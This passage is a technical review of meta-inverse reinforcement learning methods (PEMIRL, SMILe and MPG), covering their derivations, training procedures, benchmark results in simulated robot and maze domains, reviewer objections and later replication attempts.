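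L_info requires samples from p_θ(τ|m), but sampling from its formula directly is intractable. Lemma 1 shows that if the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is fully optimal for the reward log D − log(1 − D), then running the policy with a given m produces trajectories with exactly this distribution, so one can get the samples by running the policy.

To see why, recall that this reward equals f − log π. The policy that maximises its total has the form

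log π(a|s, m) = Q(s, a, m) − V(s, m)

where Q is the value of an action and V(s, m) is the log of the sum (or integral) of exp Q over all actions. With deterministic dynamics, Q(s, a, m) = f(s, a, m) + V(s′, m). Adding up log π along a trajectory makes the V terms cancel in pairs, as in the shaping proof, and leaves Σf − V(s₁, m). The policy thus chooses each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, as p_θ requires.

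The leftover term V(s₁, m) depends on the starting state, but the formula for p_θ has one Z(m) for the whole task. The lemma is therefore exact when all episodes start in the same state. Otherwise, each starting state needs its own normaliser, which is an easy fix. Random dynamics are a more serious problem.

Suppose an agent can either take 1 unit of reward for certain or gamble on a 1% chance of 5 units and otherwise get nothing. The formula for p_θ weights each outcome by its chance times the exponential of its reward, which gives winning the gamble a probability of 29%. No policy can win in more than 1% of runs. Because the formula favors high-reward outcomes even when chance decides them, the policy's trajectories can't match p_θ.

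A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that PEMIRL relies on deterministic dynamics and asked for a test with random dynamics. Yu and colleagues report a test in a maze where the point mass's moves have a small random error. PEMIRL still beat the best baseline, even though the lemma does not apply there.

### Lemma 2: training the reward to use m

The encoder is the easier of the two networks to train on L_info. The algorithm picks an m, runs the policy with it, and adjusts q to give that m a higher probability. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it needs no manual labeling because the algorithm chose each m itself. Since the prior is unknown, the algorithm samples each m from the encoder's output on a random demonstration. At the optimum, this gives the same distribution as the prior.

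The gradient of L_info with respect to the reward parameters θ would make the reward depend on m, but it is harder to compute because θ doesn't appear in log q(m|τ). The reward parameters affect L_info only by changing how likely each trajectory is. Once the policy has produced a batch, its trajectories are fixed, so differentiating log q on them with respect to θ gives zero.

Lemma 2 solves the problem with a standard identity: the derivative of an average over p_θ equals the average of the same quantity times the derivative of log p_θ. The transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so they drop out, and the learner doesn't need to know the dynamics. The result is

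∂L_info/∂θ = E[ log q(m|τ) · ( Σ ∂f(s_t, a_t, m)/∂θ − E_{τ′}[ Σ ∂f(s′_t, a′_t, m)/∂θ ] ) ]

Here τ and τ′ are trajectories that the policy produces for the same m, and the subtracted average comes from Z(m). The update raises the reward of trajectories from which the encoder recovers m better than average and lowers the reward of the others.

For example, suppose the policy in the five-cell example, with m set to A, stops on cell 2 and cell −2 equally often. The encoder gives A a probability of 0.9 after a stop on cell 2 and 0.1 after a stop on cell −2. If the reward has a free value for each cell, its gradient for task A is +0.55 for cell 2 and −0.55 for cell −2. The reward for A shifts towards cell 2, the policy then stops there more often, and the two tasks become easier to tell apart. If the encoder gave 0.5 in both cases, the gradient would be zero.

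Vaidheeswaran and colleagues write this update as a loss that is easier to code. The loss multiplies log q(m|τ) by the difference between the trajectory's total reward and the average total in its group of trajectories. Its gradient with respect to the reward's weights, with the encoder and the trajectories held fixed, is Lemma 2's estimate.

The gradient estimate is unbiased only when the policy is optimal for the current reward. PEMIRL updates the policy in every round but doesn't train it to optimality, so the gradient is approximate, as in ordinary adversarial training.

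### The training loop

Meta-training repeats these steps until it converges:

1. Draw two batches of demonstrations.
2. Use the encoder to sample an m for each demonstration in the first batch.
3. Run the policy with each m, keeping m fixed for the whole trajectory.
4. Update the encoder to give a higher probability to the m behind each of the policy's trajectories.
5. Update the reward with Lemma 2's estimate.
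6. Update the reward again by training the discriminator to separate the policy's data from the second batch of demonstrations, with m inferred from each of them.
7. Update the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

The last step of the published pseudocode appears to contain a slip. It uses log D as the policy's reward, while the paper's text and Lemma 1 use log D − log(1 − D). Only the second expression simplifies to f − log π, so the lemma's justification doesn't hold for an implementation that follows the pseudocode literally.

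The encoder is updated only in step 4. In the full objective that Yu and colleagues write, the discriminator's loss also depends on the encoder, but the loop ignores this dependence. Chen and colleagues can't restrict the encoder's training in this way. They study a mean field game, where each agent responds to the whole population's distribution over states, which differs between types of agent. They estimate this distribution by weighting each demonstration by q(m|τ). The encoder therefore also affects A, and its update includes A's gradient.

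The loop also weakens the derivation step that treats E[log p(m)] as a constant. This is true if the prior is fixed, but here m comes from the encoder. With a discrete m, an encoder that assigned every demonstration the same value would get the highest possible L_info, even though m would contain no information about the task. Step 4 doesn't necessarily move the encoder into this state, but it can't move it out either, so a good initial encoder matters.

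Meta-training produces a single policy for all tasks, which has practical drawbacks. When Liu and Zhang used PEMIRL as a baseline on simulated robot tasks, they doubled the width of its networks to give the policy enough capacity. They also removed one of the 18 training tasks because running the policy in that environment often made the simulation unstable.

### From a new demonstration to a policy

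For reward adaptation at meta-test, the encoder infers m̂ from the demonstration, and TRPO trains a new policy using f(s, a, m̂) as the reward. The true reward is used only to evaluate that policy. Only the new policy needs further training, which requires environment steps.

### The reward network

The main text writes the reward as f(s, a, m), which would allow it to depend on actions in any way. Only the appendix gives the form that Yu and colleagues used in their experiments:

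f(s, a, s′, m) = r(s, m) + γh(s′, m) − h(s, m)

This is Fu and colleagues' split with m added to both parts, since the right potential also depends on the goal. Both r and h are networks with two layers of 32 units. The formula also depends on the next state s′, which doesn't appear in the lemmas. Under deterministic dynamics this makes no difference, because s and a determine s′.

Some later papers use the name PEMIRL for a modified form of the method. The main version that Vaidheeswaran and colleagues tested on Arctic shipping has no potential term and uses the discriminator's f directly as the reward. It also infers m from three voyages by the same ship, so it requires demonstrations grouped by ship. A poor result for that version isn't necessarily evidence against the original.

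### Additions that the derivation leaves out

Yu and colleagues made several practical changes to get the method to train well.

All of PEMIRL's experiments multiply L_info by 0.1. The paper describes this as changing β, but that doesn't follow from the algebra, because the posterior p_θ(m|τ) cancels only when β is exactly 1. The scaling is instead equivalent to setting α = 10 with β = 1, which makes matching the demonstrations ten times as important relative to the other terms.

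PEMIRL initializes its encoder from Meta-IL, a simpler imitation method that trains an encoder and a policy together to copy the demonstrations. A single policy can copy both a forward and a backward walk only if m distinguishes them, so m is already informative when adversarial training begins. This initialization addresses the two weaknesses described above: an uninformative encoder leaves Lemma 2 without a gradient, and the loop can't repair an encoder that gives every demonstration the same m. It also makes it harder to tell how much of the encoder's final quality comes from L_info.

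The policy starts from random weights. Besides the reward, its training objective includes an imitation loss, with a weight of 0.01, that increases the probability of the expert's actions given the inferred m. Yu and colleagues found that this loss speeds up training. They also follow Fu and colleagues in training the discriminator on trajectories from the previous 20 rounds.

Finally, Yu and colleagues add an entropy bonus to the policy's training, with a weight of 1.0 in the maze and 0.1 elsewhere. Lemma 1 assumes a total weight of 1 on −log π. The paper doesn't specify whether the bonus replaces the −log π in the reward or is added to it, but either way some experiments depart from the lemma. The folder name of their released maze model lists the weights that the appendix recommends for the information term, the imitation loss and the entropy bonus, so they did use those settings for that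 model.

The user also has to choose how many numbers m contains. Yu and colleagues give three as the correct count for the maze, but the method also worked there with one and with five.

### One demonstration in the maze

PEMIRL's maze follows Fu and colleagues' transfer test, in which the wall moves, but each task has a different goal position. The true reward, which the learner never sees, is minus the distance to the goal, with a penalty for moving too fast. Yu and colleagues meta-train on 100 tasks with the wall on the left, so every demonstration passes on the right.

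At meta-test, the system gets one demonstration of the point mass moving to a goal that was not in meta-training. The wall is still on the left. The encoder turns the trajectory into a short vector m̂, and with m̂ fixed, r(s, m̂) assigns a reward to each position in the maze. Yu and colleagues' reward maps identify the new goal and show little sign of shaping.

Moving the wall to the right makes the meta-trained policies fail, even with the correct m̂, because they still steer to the right-hand side. A video by Yu and colleagues shows the Meta-IL policy stuck against the wall.

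For reward adaptation, a new policy trains on the inferred reward in the altered maze. The potential h may still favour the old route, since the system learned it with the wall on the left. With m̂ fixed, h acts as ordinary reward shaping, so it doesn't change which policy is best, though it could misdirect early exploration. Through trial and error, the new policy learns to reach the goal by passing the wall on its left side, a route no demonstration had shown. The code released by Yu and colleagues uses one script for meta-training and another for reward adaptation, which loads the trained reward model and learns only the policy.

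## PEMIRL: how well and how fast its rewards adapt

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL in four simulated domains, including the maze. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to walk forward or backward. In Sweeper, a robot arm sweeps an object to a goal position, and in Sawyer Pusher, a Sawyer arm pushes a mug to a goal position. The maze and the two arm domains each have 100 meta-training tasks and 30 test tasks with new goal positions. Ant has only two directions, so there is no new task to test on.

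The demonstrations come from policies that Yu and colleagues trained on the true reward, not from people. Every method gets one demonstration of each test task. The scores are mean returns on the true reward over five runs.

### Running the meta-trained policy

Yu and colleagues knew of no earlier method that learned from one demonstration in such domains after meta-training on unlabeled data, so they built two baselines. Meta-IL is the imitation method that also initializes PEMIRL's encoder, and Meta-InfoGAIL adds a GAIL-style discriminator to Meta-IL. The first test measures how well the policies generalize in an unchanged environment.

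| Method | Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Sawyer Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |
| PEMIRL | −7.37 | 846.18 | −74.17 | −27.16 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 | 871.93 | −87.06 | −27.56 |
| Meta-IL | −6.68 | 218.53 | −89.02 | −28.13 |
| Random policy | −51.39 | −55.65 | −259.71 | −106.88 |

PEMIRL closes between 88% and 95% of the gap between the random policy and the expert. Meta-InfoGAIL, which doesn't learn a reusable reward, does about as well except on Sweeper, where PEMIRL is clearly better. There would be little reason to prefer PEMIRL if the environment never changed.

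Meta-IL's score on the ant is the exception, reaching 27% of the way to the expert's. The paper doesn't explain why. A plausible cause is that Meta-IL only copies recorded actions, so it never learns to recover when the ant ends up in a pose missing from the demonstrations, whereas the other two methods also train in the simulator. The encoder is probably not the cause, since PEMIRL starts from the same one and does well.

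### Training a new policy on the inferred reward

In the second test, Yu and colleagues changed the environment after the demonstration. They ran this test in two of the four domains, using the moved barrier and the disabled ant from Fu and colleagues' work.

| What drives the agent | Maze, barrier moved | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-IL policy, no retraining | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL policy, no retraining | −29.40 | −51.08 |
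| PEMIRL policy, no retraining | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| New policy, AIRL's pooled reward | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| New policy, Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator as reward | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| New policy, PEMIRL's reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |

The two PEMIRL rows are the most useful to compare, because the same meta-training produced both the policy and the reward. The meta-trained policy fails as badly as the imitation baselines, while a new policy trained on the reward comes fairly close to the expert in the maze. In the ant domain, the new policy turns the robot in the demonstrated direction and moves it along on its two healthy legs, as Yu and colleagues' videos show for both directions.

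Retraining doesn't help the other methods, because neither AIRL's average reward nor Meta-InfoGAIL's nearly uniform discriminator output specifies the goal.

PEMIRL's reward falls short of the true one. On the disabled ant, a new policy trained with it earns 46% of the expert's score. In Fu and colleagues' own version of the test, single-task AIRL earned 41% of the score obtained with the true reward, so inferring the task from one demonstration doesn't seem to have added much to the loss. In the maze, single-task AIRL lost almost nothing, whereas PEMIRL falls 3.67 points short of the expert. Part of that gap may come from errors in inferring the goal, a step single-task AIRL doesn't need.

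The evidence that PEMIRL can infer a transferable reward for an unseen task comes only from the maze, the one domain that combines a new task with changed dynamics. The disabled ant walks in a direction that was in the training data, and Yu and colleagues did not change the dynamics in the two arm domains.

### What adaptation costs

PEMIRL can infer the reward for a new task from one demonstration, so most of the remaining work is training the new policy. Yu and colleagues measure that work in environment steps.

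| Environment steps | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-training | 32 million | 13.8 million |
| New policy on PEMIRL's reward | 5.4 million | 18 million |
| New policy on the true reward | 4 million | 15 million |

A NeurIPS reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper asked whether adaptation is better than learning from scratch in the changed environment. It isn't faster. In the maze, training on PEMIRL's reward takes 35% more steps than training on the true reward, and for the ant it takes 20% more. Yu and colleagues describe the two as comparable, but they don't give a common score that both policies had to reach. The policies trained on PEMIRL's reward also end up with lower scores, so the real difference may be larger.

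PEMIRL thus saves the work of writing a reward or collecting many demonstrations, but a new policy still needs practice because the procedure doesn't transfer what the meta-trained policy learned about moving.

Meta-training is done only once, so the number of meta-training steps per task falls as tasks are added. For ten new goals in the altered maze, the total would be 32 million steps plus ten runs of 5.4 million, or 86 million. Someone who could write down the true reward would need 40 million. For the ant, however, meta-training takes fewer steps than adapting to a single task with disabled legs.

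The time per step also varies widely between domains. On one graphics card, meta-training took about two hours in the maze and about 40 hours for the ant, which has many more state and action variables. At the same rate, the ant's 18 million adaptation steps would take about two days, though the actual time should be shorter because adaptation doesn't train the encoder or the reward.

### The ablations and an unexplained gap

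Yu and colleagues ran all their ablations in the maze with the moved barrier. In each one except the Meta-IL comparison, they trained a new policy on the learned reward.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| PEMIRL, m with three numbers | −14.13 |
| PEMIRL, m with one number | −10.58 |
| PEMIRL, m with five numbers | −15.41 |
| PEMIRL without the information term | −39.24 |
| PEMIRL, movements with random errors | −17.39 |
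| Meta-IL, movements with random errors | −30.58 |

The full method scores −14.13 here but −9.04 in the main results, on what appears to be the same test. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It compares the ablations with the baseline score of −28.61 from the main results, which suggests that Yu and colleagues considered the set-ups equivalent. None of the three reported sizes of m reaches −9.04, so the size of m could explain the gap only if they used one they didn't report.

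PEMIRL beats the baselines in either case, closing 84% of the gap between Meta-IL and the expert if the main result is right and 62% if the ablation's result is right.

The size of m also matters more than the paper suggests. Every size tested beats the baselines, but the score is best when m is a single number. Its lead over three numbers, the supposedly correct size, is nearly three times the reported spread between runs. It is unclear why three should be correct, since two coordinates are enough to specify a goal in a flat maze. For a new domain, it would make sense to try a small m first.

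Removing the information term hurts performance the most. If the reward then just ignored m, it should resemble AIRL's pooled reward, which scored −29.07. The ablated version scored ten points lower. The full method also scores five points lower in the ablations than in the main results, but that could explain only half the difference, so something besides an ignored m probably went wrong.

### What the reviewers' objections leave open

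The information-term ablation addresses a reviewer's doubt that PEMIRL needs the term, but it may not test the reviewer's alternative of training the encoder adversarially. If Yu and colleagues only removed the term from the published loop, the encoder kept its weights from Meta-IL. Those weights already distinguish goals to some extent, and the reward still failed, which would be evidence that an informative encoder alone isn't enough. Training the encoder adversarially might do better, but the paper doesn't report trying it.

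The same reviewer wanted a test with random dynamics partly because randomness would make it harder to infer the expert's goal from a demonstration. The test adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 cm to each movement in a 60 by 100 cm maze. PEMIRL loses about three points compared with the ablation without noise. This is a mild test of the objection, since errors this small would rarely hide where the expert was heading.

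The test tasks may be too close to the training tasks, and no ablation addresses this. If 100 training goals lay at random across the whole maze, a new goal would on average be about 4 cm from the nearest one, and closer if the training goals covered only part of the maze. The encoder and the reward would then mostly have to interpolate between training goals. No experiment tests whether PEMIRL could infer a goal in a region without training tasks, or a different kind of goal.

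Two reviewers criticized the baselines. One said that none of them was properly suited to the transfer test, and the other expected some to fail because they either don't take the task into account or don't recover a reward. The transfer results table supports this, since PEMIRL's reward is the only learned one there that takes m as an input. The version without the information term is a fairer comparison on this point, and it also fails. The paper lacks a comparison with AIRL trained only on the new task's demonstration, which would show how much of the result depends on meta-training.

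The objection that meta-training used fixed dynamics is harder to dismiss. A policy trained with barriers in many places might cope with the moved barrier without any of the 5.4 million extra steps. The random-error test doesn't settle this, because it leaves the barrier where it was during training. Yu and colleagues show that a reward helps when a change is unexpected, but not that it works better than training a policy for expected changes.

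Two smaller requests also went unanswered. One reviewer asked whether several demonstrations of a test task would give better results than one. If so, a few extra demonstrations could be an easy way to reduce errors in the inferred goal. Another reviewer asked how sensitive training is to the multipliers α and β, but the paper reports results only for an information term scaled by 0.1 and for no information term.

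### Later tests by other groups

Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023) used PEMIRL as a baseline in *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces MH-AIRL, a method whose policy first chooses a skill and then an action. They report that MH-AIRL outperforms earlier multi-task imitation methods on multi-stage tasks. The comparison is of learned policies, PEMIRL's weaker use case, and doesn't test PEMIRL's rewards in changed environments.

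Liu and Zhang reused that implementation in 2026 and got much worse results. They compared ten methods on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. PEMIRL had the lowest average success rate, 11.0%, with results ranging from 0.7% on block stacking to 34.2% on opening a drawer. Behavioural cloning, which copied the 2 to 25 demonstrations available for each target task, averaged 37%.

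Liu and Zhang attribute this to how much of a fixed training budget meta-training uses. This is plausible because the learning curves for their own method end at 6 to 12 million environment steps, while PEMIRL needed 32 million to converge in Yu and colleagues' maze. They were also interested in one target task at a time, so PEMIRL had no further tasks on which to reuse its meta-training. However, they don't report a longer PEMIRL run, which would test the explanation directly.

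Other differences may have contributed. Liu and Zhang initialized the other methods' policies with behavioural cloning but not PEMIRL's because, they said, its task variable can't be pre-trained that way. Yu and colleagues did something close to such pre-training when they took their encoder from Meta-IL. The robot-arm tasks also have different dynamics, although PEMIRL assumes that all tasks share the same dynamics. The differing dynamics can't be the whole explanation, because in Liu and Zhang's maze only the goal differs between tasks, and PEMIRL still reached it in just 15.4% of attempts.

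Their experiment also differs from the one-demonstration test. They included the target task in PEMIRL's training, sampling its demonstrations often enough to balance the other tasks, and measured the success rates of the resulting policy. Neither they nor Chen, Tamboli and colleagues froze PEMIRL's reward and trained a new policy on it after changing the environment, so neither study independently replicates Yu and colleagues' results of −9.04 in the maze and 152.62 on the disabled ant.

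## Conditioning the discriminator directly on demonstrations: SMILe and MPG

PEMIRL needs a mutual information term to make its reward depend on the task variable. A simpler design gives the discriminator an encoding of the demonstrations as an extra input and trains the encoder on the discriminator's loss. *SMILe* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) uses this design, and one of PEMIRL's reviewers proposed a similar one. Unlike PEMIRL, SMILe requires demonstrations already grouped by task.

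### Matching where the expert goes

Let C be the set of demonstrations that describes a task. With C as input, the policy spends a certain share of its time in each state taking each action. Call this distribution ρ_π(s, a|C), and call the expert's ρ_exp(s, a|C). If C fits several tasks, ρ_exp averages their experts, weighted by how probable each task is given C. SMILe's objective is

min over π of E_C KL( ρ_π(s, a|C) ‖ ρ_exp(s, a|C) )

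This is the reverse KL divergence, with the policy's distribution first. It heavily penalizes going where the expert rarely goes, whereas the forward KL heavily penalizes missing places the expert goes. In the five-cell example, suppose we can't tell from C whether the goal is cell 2 or cell −2. A policy that behaves like the cell-2 demonstrators has a reverse KL of 0.68 from the mixture of both groups, and a policy that peaks in the centre has 2.23. The forward KL reverses the ranking, with 6.15 for the first policy and 2.39 for the second. So under SMILe's objective, a policy that can't match an ambiguous mixture exactly tends to commit to one goal.

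Nobody can evaluate either distribution directly, so SMILe trains a discriminator D(s, a, C) to separate expert data from the policy's, and gives the policy the reward log D − log(1 − D). The best possible discriminator outputs ρ_exp/(ρ_exp + ρ_π), which makes the reward

log ρ_exp(s, a|C) − log ρ_π(s, a|C)

The reward's average over the policy's own states and actions equals the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so a small policy update that raises this reward lowers the divergence.

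A companion paper, *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019), claims that AIRL itself minimises the reverse KL. *f-IRL* (2020) disputes this because the derivation assumes an ordinary discriminator, while AIRL's contains the policy's action probabilities. AIRL's discriminator could be optimal partway through training only if exp f equalled π(a|s)·ρ_exp/ρ_π (the published formula omits the exponential). That quantity changes with the policy, so f could not be a fixed reward. SMILe uses an ordinary discriminator, so the objection doesn't affect its derivation.

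However, SMILe's reward also changes with the policy and, like GAIL's, becomes uninformative once the policy matches the expert, because the two logarithms then cancel. SMILe also has no separate potential term, so no part of its network serves as the reward to keep. Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that "imitation learning" is a more accurate name for methods that recover only a policy.

### Training on many tasks

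In each training iteration, SMILe first samples several tasks, picks demonstrations of each as context, and runs the policy once in each task's environment. It then alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy, several times each.

Only the discriminator's updates change the encoder. The discriminator trains on data from both the expert and the policy, so its loss directly reflects whether the encoding helps to tell them apart. The policy would have to learn what matters in a demonstration from the reward alone, which is a weaker signal, so it uses the encoding without updating the encoder. This also avoids training a second encoder. The encoder can combine several demonstrations, and their order doesn't affect the encoding.

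By the PEMIRL reviewer's argument, this arrangement encourages the encoder to identify the task. Grouping the demonstrations by task also helps, because the expert data and the context can come from different demonstrations of the same task. Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments show that an encoder can learn from the adversarial loss under these conditions, but not that it could do so on PEMIRL's ungrouped demonstrations.

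AIRL collects new trajectories after each policy update, which requires a lot of data when there are dozens of tasks. SMILe keeps a replay buffer of the policy's past trajectories for each task and reuses them to update both the discriminator and the policy, which it trains with SAC. The separate buffers let the discriminator compare an expert with the policy's attempts at the same task. Reusing old data makes the KL derivation approximate, because the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of past policies, and SMILe doesn't apply the importance weights that would correct for this.

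The discriminator doesn't take the environment as an input, because there is no convenient way to represent it. If the dynamics vary between tasks, the encoder has to infer what matters about them from the demonstrations.

SMILe also has a state-only variant for demonstrations without recorded actions, such as motion-capture data. Its discriminator takes pairs of consecutive states (s, s′) instead of states and actions. This differs from AIRL's state-only reward r(s). A reward on pairs of states can still depend on the dynamics, and *f-IRL* restates Fu and colleagues' result that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must depend on a single state.

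### Four tests of the policy

All of SMILe's tests measure policy generalization, so a new task takes no further training, unlike in AIRL with Reptile.

The main baseline, Meta-BC, uses the same encoder and policy networks but trains them by behavioural cloning. Meta-DAgger also clones the expert, but it can query the expert for the right action in any state the learner reaches. In the table, "thinned" means the training data keep only every twentieth step of each demonstration.

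| Measure | Meta-BC | SMILe | SMILe, state-only | Meta-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah speed error, 4 thinned demonstrations per task | 0.931 | 0.181 | 0.186 | – |
| HalfCheetah speed error, 16 thinned | 0.643 | 0.125 | 0.113 | – |
| HalfCheetah speed error, 64 thinned | 0.468 | 0.102 | 0.121 | – |
| HalfCheetah speed error, 64 complete | 0.340 | 0.118 | 0.138 | 0.082 |
| Walker return | 1,289.9 | 3,106.6 | 3,159.3 | 2,404.1 |
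| Walker score relative to the expert | −0.403 | 0.710 | 0.738 | 0.275 |
| Classification success rate | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Classification episodes without a decision | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

In the HalfCheetah test, a simulated two-legged runner has to hold a target speed between 0 and 3. SMILe with four subsampled demonstrations per task beats Meta-BC with 64 complete ones, even though Meta-BC then has 320 times as many recorded steps. The test is weaker evidence about performance on new tasks, because training speeds are 0.1 apart and test speeds lie halfway between them. A policy that perfectly held the nearest training speed would have an error of only 0.05, less than half of SMILe's lowest error.

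The Ant test has 32 training goals on a circle of radius 2 and 16 test goals, each about 0.2 from the nearest training goal. Ghasemipour and colleagues measure how close the ant comes to the goal at any point in the episode, whether or not it stops there. SMILe approaches most test goals and Meta-DAgger does about as well, but Meta-BC barely gets near most of them.

The Walker test varies the dynamics between tasks, with 50 settings for training and 25 for testing, and gives the policy one expert trajectory as context. The relative score is 0 for a policy trained only in the unmodified environment and 1 for an expert trained in the test environment. SMILe scores about 0.71, while Meta-BC scores below 0. Meta-DAgger also scores lower than SMILe, perhaps because small errors in copying actions make the walker fall. SMILe's objective penalizes falling directly, since the expert never visits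 the states that follow a fall.

A SMILe policy meta-trained on varied dynamics handled new dynamics without retraining, which gives some support to the PEMIRL reviewer who suggested this kind of training. But SMILe's demonstration comes from an expert acting under the new dynamics. PEMIRL's maze test is harder because the wall moves after the demonstration.

The classification test measures whether SMILe can combine several demonstrations. The ant sees two points in four dimensions, one from each side of a hidden plane, and must walk to one of two places depending on which point comes first. One to eight demonstrations show correct choices. SMILe's success rate is 0.68, well above Meta-BC's 0.50, which is chance, but not high for this problem. By a rough calculation, simply checking whether the two points differ in the same direction as the pair in a single demonstration gives the right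 choice about three quarters of the time. SMILe has to learn such a rule from 64 training tasks, and its result shows that it uses the demonstrations, though not efficiently.

### What the reviewers doubted

The NeurIPS reviewers of *SMILe* (2019) viewed it favourably overall but questioned its novelty and its comparisons. One described the idea as "AIRL with conditioning" and noted that the paper offered no theory. Another thought the biggest difference from AIRL was the reuse of old data, which SMILe takes from earlier work.

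The submitted version compared SMILe only with Meta-BC, which one reviewer called a rather weak baseline. Another asked for comparisons with meta-reinforcement learning and with other methods of meta-inverse reinforcement learning, in particular one that first trains a generative model of whole trajectories. Ghasemipour and colleagues added Meta-DAgger and report that ordinary reinforcement learning fails on the Ant task because it doesn't explore well enough. The area chair cited the added experiments as a reason for NeurIPS to accept the paper. The published version still doesn't compare SMILe with a competing meta-inverse method, so the case for preferring SMILe depends on the claim that it needs less computation, which the paper argues for but doesn't measure.

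A reviewer also wanted tests on tasks outside the training range. The HalfCheetah and Ant tests only cover interpolation. The Walker test is harder because several properties of the dynamics vary at once, but it does not deliberately test extrapolation either.

Nobody in this exchange asked for a test of whether SMILe's learned reward can train a new policy. The reward would probably do no better than Meta-InfoGAIL's comparable discriminator, which failed that test.

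### Learning a task without the other environments

SMILe has to run its policy in every training environment. Liu and Zhang remove this requirement with MPG (Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL), which learns one target task at a time. It uses a few demonstrations of the target task and many of related tasks, and it interacts only with the target environment.

Ordinary AIRL also needs only the target environment, but it does not use demonstrations of other tasks. Few-shot imitation learns from related demonstrations without interacting with any environment. In MPG's setting, object positions and the robot's starting pose vary between episodes, so a few demonstrations of the target task cover only a fraction of the situations the policy will face. Related tasks may differ in dynamics as well as rewards.

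MPG's discriminator d(τ, s, a) takes a whole demonstration τ and one state-action pair, and estimates the probability that the pair is expert behaviour for the task in τ. In the standard form of a classification loss, it minimises

−E[log d(τⁱ, sⁱ, aⁱ)] − E[log(1 − d(τⁱ, sʲ, aʲ))] − E[log(1 − d(τ, s, a))]

In the first term, the pair comes from an expert on the same task i as the demonstration, and d should be high. The second term uses a pair from an expert on a different task j, and the third uses the policy's own data. In both of these, d should be low. (The published formula has log(1 − d) in the first term and log d in the others. Minimising that version has no lower limit, and maximising it would make d high for the wrong behaviour, so the experiments presumably used the standard form.)

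The second term makes the other environments unnecessary. SMILe's discriminator learns to use the context by comparing each task's expert with the policy's attempts at that task. MPG's discriminator can learn this from recorded demonstrations alone, because competent behaviour for the wrong task counts as a negative example.

### A learned distance to the expert's states

A discriminator gives little guidance when the policy is far from the expert's states, because it rates all actions there as equally unlike the expert's. MPG therefore also learns a function p(s) that estimates the number of steps from a state to the nearest expert state. Liu and Zhang call this function proximity, but it measures distance, so it is zero at expert states and increases further away.

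Measuring this distance directly would mean running the policy from every state. MPG instead pushes p up on states that the policy visits, subject to two constraints:

- p(s) ≤ p(s′) + ζ for every observed step from s to s′;
- p(s) = 0 for every expert state.

The first constraint limits how much the distance can shrink in one step. If the policy has ever gone from s to an expert state in three steps, p(s) can be at most 3ζ, and the shortest known path sets the tightest limit. Training replaces the constraints with penalties, so p satisfies them only approximately:

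maximise E[ p(s) − α(p(s) − p(s′) − ζ)⁺ ] − β E|p(s_e)|

(x)⁺ is x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and s_e is an expert state. The experiments use α = 100, β = 5 and ζ = 0.001, and keep p between 0 and 1. The expert states come from the few target demonstrations and from states in the policy's own runs where d is above a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, so p also benefits from the related tasks.

The complete reward, with d now conditioned on a target-task demonstration, is

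R(s, a, s′) = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

With λ = 100, moving one step closer to the expert's states adds about 0.1 to the reward, while d adds between 0 and 1 at each step.

### Whether the distance term is a potential

The distance term resembles the potential term in AIRL, and if it had exactly that form, it would speed up learning without changing which policy is best for d. Setting Φ(s) = −λp(s) in the shaping formula gives

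γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = λ[p(s) − γp(s′)]

MPG leaves out the γ, and its term works out to

λ[p(s) − p(s′)] = λ[p(s) − γp(s′)] − λ(1 − γ)p(s′)

Without the factor λ, the difference from an exact potential term is −(1 − γ)p(s′), which vanishes when there is no discounting (γ = 1). Even then, if a time limit ends the episode, the distance of the last state remains in the total, and shaping invariance holds only if that distance is the same for every policy.

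With discounting, the extra term penalizes each step by the distance remaining after it. Liu and Zhang don't state their discount factor. With the common value of 0.99, the penalty equals p(s′), so it could be as large as the maximum value of d, though it is only 0.05 at a distance of 50 steps.

A penalty this small can still change the best policy. Suppose an agent is 50 steps from the nearest expert state, and d is 0.03 at the agent's current state and zero everywhere else. Under d alone, staying forever is worth 3 and leaving is worth 0.03. MPG's distance term adds nothing for staying and 3.95 for walking to the expert state, so leaving becomes better. An exact potential term would have kept the original ranking. The example is artificial, since d should be high at expert states and would normally favour going there too. MPG's designers would probably welcome this change, but it means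 that shaping invariance doesn't apply.

Restoring γ would fix this, but it would also give the agent a reward of λ(1 − γ)p(s) per step for standing still far from the expert. That reward doesn't change the best policy, though it could mislead a policy early in training.

The cancellation also requires p to stay fixed. Each p(s′) subtracted at one step should cancel the p(s) added at the next, but if p changes in between, a remainder is left. MPG updates p throughout training, as the policy reaches new states and more of them count as expert states. Within a batch scored with one version of p, the terms still cancel when γ = 1, but the policy's learning target keeps changing as p is updated.

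Even an exact potential term would only preserve the policies that are optimal under d. It wouldn't make the reward disentangled, because d depends on actions and changes with the policy.

### MPG's results

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on the nine tasks on which PEMIRL averaged 11.0%. They initialised the policies with behavioural cloning and then trained them with PPO. Success rates are means over five runs, and the last column gives the best of the nine baselines on each task.

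| Task | Target demonstrations | MPG | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 94.1% | 96.0% (goal proximity) |
| Block stacking | 25 | 61.6% | 25.9% (GAIL) |
| Open drawer | 5 | 94.1% | 66.4% (transformer cloning) |
| Lock door | 10 | 57.6% | 52.0% (conditioned cloning) |
| Unlock door | 5 | 78.6% | 61.4% (conditioned cloning) |
| Slide plate back | 5 | 63.9% | 35.5% (GAIL) |
| Open door | 2 | 97.0% | 50.2% (GAIL) |
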